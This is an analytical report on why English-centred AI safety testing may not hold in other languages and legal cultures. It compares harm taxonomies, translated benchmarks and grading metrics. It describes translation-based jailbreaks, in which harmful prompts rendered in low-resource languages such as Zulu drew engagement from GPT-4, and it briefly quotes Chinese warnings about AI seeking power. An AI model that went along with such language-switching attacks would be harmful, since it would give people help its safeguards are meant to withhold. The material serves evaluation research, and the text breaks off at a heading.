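# Cultural and linguistic diversity in the shared understanding of AI security risks and their mitigation

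## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers test their models for harmful behaviour before release, and a growing number of governments test them too. In a typical safety evaluation, testers give the model a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, compare the answers with a list of harms and report the result as a percentage. Developers use the results to choose safeguards, which are any measures, trained into the model or added around it, that keep it from giving harmful help. Governments want results that they can compare and share, so a group of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first meeting, in November 2024, brought together 11 countries and regions, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025). The network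 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members jointly test models in several languages.

Most of the evidence, however, comes from tests in English, and those tests use definitions of harm from a few countries. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly asked whether this evidence holds for people who write to a model in Hausa, Tamil or Spanish.

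### Safety and security

Safety, in the narrower sense, concerns harm that comes from a system's own behaviour. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites examples of a model that presented toxic local products as safe for humans when it answered in Hausa. Nobody had to attack the model to cause this. Security concerns harm from people who attack or misuse a system. OpenAI's *Korean-language malware support* (2025) describes accounts that worked mainly in Korean, sought help with malicious software and drafted phishing emails. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no evidence that the model had given them capabilities beyond what was already public. The field uses the term "uplift" for how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

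One weakness can lead to both kinds of harm. As Peppin and colleagues point out, a malicious user may look for a language with weak safeguards, while an ordinary speaker of that language may get harmful answers without knowing that protection is missing. The distinction affects which languages testers should focus on. For safety, it makes sense to begin with the most widely spoken languages. An attacker can use any language the model understands, with the help of machine translation, so a language with few speakers may matter as much for security as one with many.

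Many sources use "safety" for both safety and security. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found the term used in three senses: whether a model produces hateful or otherwise harmful content, whether it withstands jailbreaks (prompts meant to get help that the model's safeguards should withhold), and whether a model that can act through software tools will commit fraud or leak private data. A reader who doesn't distinguish these senses could mistake the Kiswahili component of the International Network's third joint test, which covered fraud and data leakage, for evidence about hate speech or self-harm in Kiswahili. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail to find its weaknesses, can serve safety or security.

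### The argument, step by step

The case for doubting English evidence runs as follows.

1. People use AI models, and misuse them, in many languages.
2. Developers and researchers do most safety training and testing in English.
3. Safeguards that work in English may fail, or work differently, in other languages.
4. Definitions of harm from one society may not fit another.
5. Conclusions from English tests may therefore be wrong elsewhere, and mitigations chosen on the strength of them may miss their target.

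Steps 1 to 3 are empirical. Step 4 combines facts about laws and norms with a judgement about whose norms should count. Step 5 is an inference that also depends on how much error a decision-maker will accept.

Step 1 would be false if nearly all use and misuse took place in English, but the figures for ChatGPT rule that out. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), over half of active users on individual plans mainly use another language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. The evidence on misuse consists of individual cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, likely from China, whose operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and often wanted comments in English. The model refused some requests, including ones for personal attacks on a Chinese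 dissident, and fulfilled others. *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) also reports prompts in one language and output in another, with Russian prompts and mostly English output. A test in which the question and answer are in the same language does not resemble this kind of use. These cases include only accounts that OpenAI caught, so they cannot show what share of misuse happens in each language.

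Counts of languages support step 2. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most multilingual safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) cover between 10 and 20, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The benchmarks that Lemofouet and colleagues list fit that range: XSafety has 10 languages, LinguaSafe 12, ML-Bench 14 and PolygloToxicityPrompts 17. Peppin and colleagues note that digital text of any kind is easy to obtain for only about 1,500 languages.

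Research is even more lopsided. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops of 2020 to 2024. Of the roughly 220 that concerned safety, about three quarters studied English alone. In 2024, 118 safety papers studied only English, while 35 covered any other language. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth of the attention that English did. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, which suggests that their writers assumed the results applied generally.

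The number of languages a dataset lists can also overstate how well it covers each one. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets one language at a time and found no self-harm or sexual-content material written natively in Hausa or Swahili. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain a few hundred machine-translated prompts for a particular language, checked by one person.

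It is harder to establish what companies do in private. Among 24 top-ranked models with a published technical report, Yong and colleagues counted 20 with wide multilingual support and only 5 whose developers reported multilingual safety training and red teaming. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it. Step 2 would fail if developers disclosed that they had trained and tested safeguards at comparable depth in many languages. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported for the first time the gap in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages, but this gap doesn't measure which requests the model will refuse.

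A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training and testing AI models, however many people speak it. A language is commonly counted as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. By that rule Swahili is low-resource, although it is one of the most widely spoken African languages. Onuoha and colleagues instead put Swahili in a middle tier, because developers can find more datasets for it than for Hausa.

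Step 3 concerns cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language carries over to another. Because the step is worded with "may", a single failure makes it true, so the size and direction of the differences matter more than their existence. Some differences are large. In *RedVox* (2026), a test of eight speech models in five languages, 5.1% of answers to English requests were unsafe, against 10.0% in the other languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is less worrying. Two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, have a perfect safety score on both the 670 English prompts and the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other twelve models score on average 0.03 lower on the full set than on the English prompts. English makes up a quarter of the full set, so the gap between English and the other languages is closer to 0.04.

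A model can also be less safe in English than in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates by language, meaning the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives an unsafe answer. For Llama-70B the rate is 11.9% in English, 1.2% in Dutch and 0.8% in Estonian. For Olmo-32B it is 4.1% in English and 17.6% in Albanian. Step 3 would be false of a model whose rates stayed level across languages, under both plain questions and determined attack. A perfect score in four languages is some evidence of that, though harder prompts might reveal differences that the test did not.

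Step 4 combines a factual claim with a value judgement. It is hard to dispute that laws and taboos differ between countries, but whether a model ought to follow them is a question of values. Someone who thinks one standard should apply everywhere can accept all the facts about local opinion and still reject the step. The step is also weaker for some harms than for others. For the Aya red-teaming dataset, annotators in eight languages labelled each harmful prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if the harm depends on a particular culture or history. Step 4 would be false if the local group turned out to be empty or trivial.

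The conclusion in step 5 does not necessarily follow. English results could be somewhat wrong for Bengali and still lead to the right decision if the errors are small or the chosen mitigation works regardless of language. For example, a developer who keeps dangerous technical material out of the training data in every language relies less on the model's ability to recognise a harmful request in Bengali. Mitigation is more likely to be misdirected when nobody knows which part of a system failed. Many products include a guard model, a separate model that screens prompts or answers for harmful content. Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether failures outside English start in the main model, in such filters or in both, so a developer could spend money retraining the wrong one without protecting anyone.

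### Language and culture

Steps 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because a speaker of another language usually also lives under other laws, but one difference occurs without the other often enough to matter. French is spoken in France, Québec and Senegal, and Peppin and colleagues note that annotations in French may centre on the history and references of France and neglect those of other French-speaking places. English has the same problem. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent accused of adopting Western values. A grader in London could easily miss the insult. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a filter for Taiwanese Mandarin needs knowledge of Taiwan from its basic training onwards, and that adjusting it later with translated safety data will not be enough.

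The reverse case is one country with many languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts about South Asian matters such as caste, religion and politics, translated into 12 Indic languages with over 1.2 billion speakers. The safety verdicts agreed across languages in only 12.8% of cases, even though the subject matter stayed the same. Differences in what South Asians consider harmful cannot easily explain that figure. Either the models behaved differently across languages, or translation and grading introduced differences.

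A translated test can show whether a model treats the same request alike in two languages, but its users may think it shows more than that. To find out whether a model handles what people in another country would ask, evaluators need prompts from that country or transcreated prompts. Transcreation means replacing the people, institutions and laws in a test item with local ones while keeping its intent.

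### An evaluation from start to finish

An evaluator might use the harmless question "Where can I buy fireworks for my sister's wedding?" to test whether a model misclassifies it as a request for explosives.

Before anyone writes such a question, someone draws up a hazard taxonomy, which lists and defines the harm categories the test covers. Onuoha and colleagues use six: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Other taxonomies add weapons or illegal goods, and what those categories cover can depend on local law. Some countries let adults buy fireworks in a shop and others ban private sales, so the wedding question may fall well outside the category in one country and on its edge in another. A taxonomy can also omit a category altogether, such as caste if it was drafted without South Asia in mind.

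Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, divides test prompts into single harmful requests, single benign requests on sensitive topics, and longer conversations. For languages other than English, evaluators mostly translate existing prompts. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong et al., 2025) describes existing multilingual benchmarks as mainly translations of English datasets that lack culturally grounded unsafe content. A careless translation could turn "fireworks" into something closer to "explosives" and make a harmless question look suspicious. Translation can also remove the harmful intent from a prompt, so that a model looks safe because it was not asked for anything dangerous.

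If the model then declines the request, that is a refusal, and declining a harmless request, such as the wedding question, is an over-refusal. The model might also reply in English, name shops in the wrong country or produce nonsense, and a yes-or-no score hides these differences. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises benchmarks for treating safety as a binary matter of refusal, and so missing answers in which a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. In languages that a model handles badly, benchmarks may also confuse failures of safety with failures of grammar. Apertus-70B, one of the models in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gets stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, which leaves few answers to score. *RedVox* has a separate category, "safe by accident", for answers that are harmless only because the model misunderstood. These make up 9.9% of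 the answers from GPT-realtime2, the safest model in that test, and might not be safe if the model understood the language better.

People can grade the answers, but large tests usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. These judges are likely to be less reliable in low-resource languages, where they have the same shortage of training data as the models under test. *S-Eval* (2024) translated the answers into English before grading, which avoids the need to judge in a foreign language but adds a second round of translation errors. Grading also requires local knowledge. For example, a list of fireworks dealers is a good answer where selling fireworks is legal, but may help someone break the law where it is not.

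Finally, the evaluator condenses the grades into a summary rate. For harmful prompts this is the attack success rate, which is 5% if 50 of 1,000 prompts get unsafe answers. For harmless prompts it is the share of over-refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) objects that aggregate attack rates often mix the effects of the prompts, the model, the testing budget and the language, which makes comparisons between them misleading. Averaging over languages hides even more information. Yong and colleagues recalculated older results for ten languages and found that ChatGPT had a higher average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2, 85.6 against 82.2. In Bengali, however, ChatGPT scored 62.6 and PaLM-2 78.1. A public agency in Bangladesh that chose between the two by their average scores would have picked the worse one for its users.

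## What counts as a risk differs with language, law and culture

A harmlessness score for Bengali helps an agency in Bangladesh only if the people who wrote the test and the people who will use the model mean roughly the same thing by harm. They often do, but when they don't, the cause may be a word with two translations, a list of harms that omits something the agency cares about, or a difference between countries in what the law permits.

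### One word for safety and security

English is one of the few languages with separate words for safety and security, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*. Chinese uses "anquan" for both, Spanish "seguridad" and German "Sicherheit". When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the Center for AI Policy saw a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus. In a literal translation into any of those three languages, the old and new names would be identical.

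Speakers can add a second word when they need to distinguish safety from security. Aviation officials writing in Spanish use "seguridad operacional" for the safety of flying and "seguridad de la aviación" for protection against hijackers. Translation becomes difficult when a text uses only "seguridad", because the translator has to choose between the two meanings.

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has two English titles. Its Chinese drafters supplied one that begins "Basic security requirements", while the English edition of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) has "Basic Safety Requirements". Its translators explain that the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, and only secondarily deliberate abuse or sabotage. They still use "security" in places, such as the clause on data leaks. A reader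 who saw both titles could easily take them for two standards. Neither English word suits the risks at the top of the standard's list, such as incitement to separatism or harm to the national image, because these are neither malfunctions nor attacks on a computer system.

The same ambiguity affects how foreigners read Chinese promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses "anquan" once where the English version has "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. Ten of the signatories had contributed to the national standard, so they probably understood the word as the standard does, with political security first.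 In sample test questions partly written by one of the main drafting bodies, the democratisation of Taiwan counts as "undermining national unity".

That is a fair warning about the word "safety", but weaker evidence about the companies' intentions, since a developer can screen its model for separatism and still intend to keep its promises about catastrophic risks. Negotiators can avoid much of the confusion by naming the conduct they want to prevent, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, instead of relying on the word "safety".

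### Which harms the lists contain

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops tests for AI systems. The benchmark sorts harmful answers into 12 hazard categories, which its designers intend as a baseline for all models in all regions. The Chinese standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and regulators use it when companies file a service for approval.

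| Harm | AILuminate | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Named | Named |
| Privacy | Named | Named, with personal information as a separate item |
| Defamation | False and damaging claims about living people | Damage to reputation and, separately, to honour |
| Hate and discrimination | Demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics | Eight named grounds, including regional origin and occupation |
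| Violence | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing violent crime | Promoting violence, terrorism or extremism |
| Sexual content | Pornography and erotic chat | Promoting obscenity or pornography |
| Specialised advice | Health, financial, legal or electoral advice without a disclaimer | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medicine and finance |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Not named |
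| Child sexual exploitation | Named | Not named |
| Suicide and self-harm | Named | Not named; the nearest item is endangering someone's physical or mental health |
| Fraud, hacking and drug crime | Named | Not named |
| Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image | Not named | Named |
| False and harmful information in general | Not named | Named |
| Trade secrets and unfair competition | Not named | Named |

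A harm that the Chinese list doesn't name may still be forbidden, because one item covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Being named matters more for testing, because companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the groups on socialist values and discrimination and at least 20 for each of the others. A company could meet those minimums without including any questions about nerve gas. By contrast, AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for every category in its official set, including indiscriminate weapons.

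Even when both lists name a harm, the same answer can be acceptable under one and a violation under the other. AILuminate's rule on hate allows answers that demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history, so an answer that called street sweepers worthless would pass, though it would count as occupational discrimination in China. AILuminate's graders also check whether medical advice carries a disclaimer, not whether it is correct, so a grossly wrong dose is acceptable if a warning is attached. For a medical service, the Chinese standard treats content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge as a risk in itself.

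These differences depend on the regulator and have little to do with language. The Chinese test bank must cover every language that a service supports, so a Chinese company's English answers have to meet the same definitions as its Chinese ones. The standard also calls for at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by having its model decline everything political.

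Chinese officials do address weapons of mass destruction, although a comparison of these two documents alone would suggest otherwise. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to the framework's passages on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, on loss of human control, and on defects that spread from openly released models to the products built on them. The framework divides risks into inherent, application and derivative ones, with examples ranging from hallucinated answers to carbon emissions (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, adds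 falling demand for labour, pressure on water and land, and users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

None of those last items is among AILuminate's 12 categories, but their absence is weak evidence about Western priorities, because AILuminate grades one answer to one prompt and no single answer can reveal a fall in employment. The clearest cultural and political difference is in the items on state power and national unity. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, made a similar distinction within the standard's 2024 forerunner. CSET considered risks such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement to be widely recognised abroad, and the guidance on China's political system and history to be specific to the Chinese internet.

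A universal category of harm can also miss its local forms. Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft, told an Indian audience that caste concerns her more than race and that most Western models understand little about it (Outlook Business, *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality*, 2026). AILuminate's phrase "sensitive personal characteristics" is broad enough to include caste, but to test for it, someone still has to write a prompt about caste and the grader has to recognise a caste insult.

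The first version of MLCommons' benchmark treated every locale in the same way. For the Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes, MLCommons went to Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, because its main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, Tattle worked with social workers, journalists and psychologists to produce 1,000 prompts in each category. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes work to adapt the 12 categories themselves for each region, starting in Asia. That should make the benchmark fit each place better, but it would make scores harder to compare if, for example, "hate" covers different things in Korea and India.

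### A request that is lawful in one country

Even when the categories match perfectly, a test item can fail because local law determines whether the request is harmful. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which government institutes gave two models the same prompts in ten languages. One prompt, about T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot died in 1965 and that Canadian copyright in all his work expired on 1 January 2016, 50 years after his death.

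In the United Kingdom, where protection lasts 70 years after an author's death, Eliot's poem stays in copyright until the end of 2035. The date of death also matters, because Canada has since moved to 70 years for works that were still protected, without reviving copyrights that had already run out. The same prompt about a poet who died a decade after Eliot would therefore be a valid test in both countries.

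An error of this kind favours models that refuse. A model gets credit for a safe answer when it refuses a request that is lawful in Canada, and may fail if it helps, even though helping infringes nobody's copyright. However, the test's criteria also count plagiarism as a violation, and a student who hands in Eliot's lines as original work is cheating even where the poem is free to copy. One bad item moves the category's score by only one percentage point, because the Cantonese set had 100 intellectual-property prompts. But the Canadian reviewers mention that "some" prompts became invalid, and the Eliot poem is only their example.

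The case also shows why a language is a poor proxy for a jurisdiction. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers across southern China, South-East Asia, North America and elsewhere. The Canadian team wrote its prompts in the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A reader who knew only the language of the prompts could not have known which country's copyright law to use.

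Cultural norms may also affect how models answer. Annotators in the joint test found that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and attributed this to politeness. In Farsi, a model would often steer towards a harmless topic without saying that it was declining. When asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English but disagreed only gently in Farsi, replying that girls could benefit from education. Both answers were acceptable under the guidelines, but the Farsi reviewer worried that such mildness could reinforce sexist beliefs. Only one person reviewed the Farsi answers. The models were also less fluent in Farsi than in English, so some replies may have been vague because the model only partly understood the question, not because of politeness.

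### Global and local harms

Researchers had tried to separate shared harms from local ones before governments took up the problem. To build the Aya red-teaming dataset, Aakanksha and colleagues (*The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, 2024) paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts, translate them into English, mark the type of harm and label each one global or local. They chose this slower method because synthetic prompts usually start in English and carry Western concerns into the translations.

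By their definition, a local harm is one whose full extent nobody can grasp without deeper knowledge of a culture or its history. This fits an insult such as "banana" well, because a reader in London who learns what the word means will probably agree that it is offensive. The definition is a poor fit for the Chinese question about Taiwan, since people in Beijing and Taipei understand the subject equally well and disagree about whether the answer does any harm. Better-informed annotators can correct errors that come from not knowing a culture, but they cannot settle a dispute about values. The labels also require some guesswork, because a Filipino speaker has to estimate what Serbs or Egyptians would recognise.

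*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is based on written norms and laws, so it depends less on annotators' intuitions about the rest of the world. Its 2,342 test questions draw on human-checked cultural norms and legal policies from 50 countries. An automatic grader assesses whether an answer suits the situation, gets the relevant norms and laws right, and covers all of them. Models available in 2024 did poorly. The researchers then trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers, in which the better ones cited the relevant norm or law where necessary. It outperformed GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on all three measures.

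That result suggests that much of the failure came from missing knowledge or from a tendency to give the same answer everywhere, both of which training can change. It doesn't settle whether a model should comply with every rule it has learned. A model could score high on respecting local policy by obeying a censorship law as readily as a food-safety law. People in one country may also hold different norms on the same matter, as Indians do on caste.

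### Which risks come first

Two governments may accept the same list of risks and still disagree about what to test with a limited budget. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that AI stays safe as it moves between countries once they align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Liz Orembo, who works for the policy institute Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, objects in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. Orembo reports that a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards, and that a South African delegate wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister, Orembo adds,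 observed that evidence about AI risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

Orembo separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut out informal workers because they have no payslips, or an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. Orembo argues that a published risk report protects people only if courts, regulators or journalists can act on what it reveals, so a report that works in one country may achieve nothing in another. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm where those institutions are weak.

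Better tests could catch some of these harms, but not all. Orembo cites a preliminary report from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which highlighted machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article on the news site Rest of World, discusses the same gap in protection. Digital Trends, summarizing that article, identifies the language as Tigrinya, spoken mainly in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and adds that machine translation confused smallpox with syphilis. A medical test in Tigrinya could catch both mistakes if its graders checked accuracy rather than accepting a disclaimer. But testers cannot determine whether a welfare office hears appeals by prompting a model, whatever language they use.

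The evidence on priorities consists of statements by delegates, officials and specialists. It reflects what governments press for in Geneva, and their citizens might rank the risks differently. There is also less opposition in these articles than their titles suggest. Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate and asks for African institutions that can test imported systems. Bali rejects the idea of a "Global South problem" and wants universal protocols and evaluation methods that work across cultures. Both want common methods to cover more harms and more people. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have a practical interest in this because they increasingly buy systems designed in the West, and Brookings notes that China has also greatly increased its AI exports to these regions. An importing country may therefore receive products built to two different lists of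 harms without having helped to write either list.

### Evidence of convergence

Official positions on the most severe risks have moved closer together. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. Framework 2.0 followed in September. Jiang quotes it as saying that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, with "risks of vying with humanity for control". It proposes keeping sensitive data on weapons out of training, leaving final decisions to humans and installing circuit breakers for extreme situations, measures that would be familiar to a Western safety researcher.

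Chinese specialists have also highlighted these passages. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the discussion of extreme risks among the framework's most important updates. According to Jiang, Hong also wrote that the framework's new principle on loss of control must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Sheehan and Singer say the passage on weapons may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably includes knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

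Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience for Framework 2.0 was domestic, although it came with an official English translation and refers to China's international initiatives. The authorities released it during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the week after, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. This makes it more likely that the new passages reflect what Chinese officials worry about and are not just diplomacy.

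These concerns have not yet led to a testing requirement, though. The framework isn't binding, and Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the main driver of China's binding AI rules. China Media Project's doubts about convergence hold up well on political content but are harder to sustain on weapons and loss of control, which Chinese officials now describe in much the same terms as their foreign counterparts. A testing requirement could follow quickly. Four months after the first framework, the standards committee published a draft plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. As long as the list in GB/T 45654-2025 stays the same, however, a company can fill its question bank without including any questions about weapons or loss of control.

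## Whether a model's safeguards carry over from English

A test can cover the right harms and still mislead if the model recognises a harmful request in one language but misses it in another. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such gaps by giving a model the same requests in several languages and comparing the answers. Their results differ on the size of the gap and, for some models, on its direction. Much of the disagreement comes from how they count failures.

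### The first tests

Two groups published tests of safeguards in languages other than English in October 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, into 12 languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and translated its answers back into English. Human annotators then recorded whether GPT-4 had engaged with each request, declined it or written something unclear.

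| Group | Share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with | At least one of the four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53%, Scots Gaelic 43%, Hmong 29%, Guarani 16% | 79% |
| Mid-resource | Bengali 13%, Thai 10%, Hebrew 7%, Ukrainian 2% | 22% |
| High-resource | Hindi 7%, Arabic 4%, Mandarin 3%, Italian 1% | 11% |
| English | 1% | |

The 79% figure that later papers usually repeat counts an attack as successful if it works in any of four low-resource languages, while the English figure allows only one attempt. Extra attempts raise a success rate by themselves, as *How I Aligned Your Model* points out about attacks that try several wordings. But they cannot account for most of the gap, because allowing four attempts in high-resource languages produced a success rate of only 11%. A security team has reason to worry about the 79%, but the relevant figure for someone who asks once in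 Zulu is 53%.

Unclear answers made up about two thirds of the total in Hmong and Guarani, where GPT-4 often identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. Sometimes it misread the request, for example by mistaking a computer "script" for the script of a play. If we exclude the unclear answers, GPT-4 engaged with 86% of the Hmong requests and 47% of the Guarani ones. GPT-4's poor command of these languages therefore explains much of why the rates in the table are low. Yong and colleagues did not establish how often the translation was at fault instead. They also noticed that a well-known English jailbreak drew more detailed harmful answers than translation did.

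The second group, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), built MultiJail, a test set of 315 prompts in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, they distinguished users who meet harmful content unintentionally from users who set out to defeat the safeguards. Models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. This gap appeared even when users were not trying to defeat the safeguards, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) stresses.

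Both groups concluded that safety training had failed to generalise. Yong and colleagues informed OpenAI before they published and called for red teaming in many more languages.

### Counting only what the model gets right in English

The raw failure rate in Zulu includes both requests that the model would have answered unsafely in any language and requests that it answers unsafely only because they are in Zulu. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) separates the two by counting only the prompts that a model answered safely in English. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 test prompts safely in English, but answers 24 of those 80 unsafely in language L. The failure rate for L is then 24 out of 80, or 30%.

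Migone tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Mean failure rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Failures were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all the models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, sorts the models into four groups by how their safety changes outside English. The share of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points from English to the low-resource languages in the most vulnerable group, and by about 15 points in a moderate group. Word order had no meaningful effect, and Welo Data attributes the differences between language families to how much data the models have for each.

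Migone's metric measures less than its percentages suggest, because it ignores any prompt on which the model does better outside English. In the invented example, the model gave unsafe answers to 20 prompts in English. If it answered all 20 safely in language L, its only unsafe answers in L would be the 24 that make up the 30% failure rate on the other 80 prompts, and the two languages would be nearly level. A model that varies its wording between attempts will also fail on some of those 80 "safe" prompts if testers repeat them in English, so the natural comparison for the failure rate in L is the failure rate on English repeats, not zero.

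Migone cautions that machine translation sometimes garbles text, most often in the languages where the models fail most. The ranking of languages by vulnerability may therefore reflect the translator's failures as much as the models'. Garbling explains differences between models less well, since they all received the same text and the differences persisted under every control Migone applied.

The second caveat is that a model's rank can depend on how the failure rate is calculated. Migone used three rules for conditioning on safe English answers, and nine of the ten models changed places, even though all three rules estimate the same quantity from the same answers. This could happen because a cautious model passes nearly every prompt in English, so nearly all of them, including the difficult ones, stay in its calculation. Only the prompts that were easy to refuse remain for a lax model, so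 the two percentages come from different sets of questions. A buyer who chose a model by its place in such a ranking would be relying on a statistician's choice of rule.

### How much agreement to expect

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also used the English version of each prompt as a reference, but their agreement figure measures whether a model treats a prompt the same way across 12 Indic languages. Their IndicSafe test uses 500 prompts that researchers wrote in English and native speakers translated. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model counts as consistent on a prompt only if its answers in all 12 languages get the same label, which happened in 12.8% of cases.

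Requiring the same label in every language is a demanding standard. A refusal in Hindi and a harmless answer in Tamil count as a disagreement, although neither hurts anyone. The agreement rate also falls as the number of languages grows. If each language independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, two languages would both get it about 71% of the time, but all 12 would get it only about 12% of the time. The same model could therefore appear much less consistent in a test of 12 languages than in a test of two.

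Grading errors lower the figure further. Bilingual annotators checked 5% of the answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the mix of labels in the study, GPT-4o and the annotators chose the same label for roughly three answers in four. If errors at that rate were independent across 12 languages, even a perfectly consistent model would score below 12.8%. The true effect is probably smaller, because a grader tends to repeat the same mistake across translations and people also disagree about borderline answers. Even so, 12.8% does not measure how often changing the language exposes someone to harm.

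The underlying labels are more informative. Of the 60,000 answers, 18.7% were labelled unsafe. About half the answers from two small models, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, were unsafe, while 84% of Grok-3's were safe. Answers to a prompt asking whether Brahmins are superior to other castes were labelled unsafe in English and Hindi, but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Such differences are a concern for an Indian public service that has to treat its users alike.

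### Silence, nonsense and refusal

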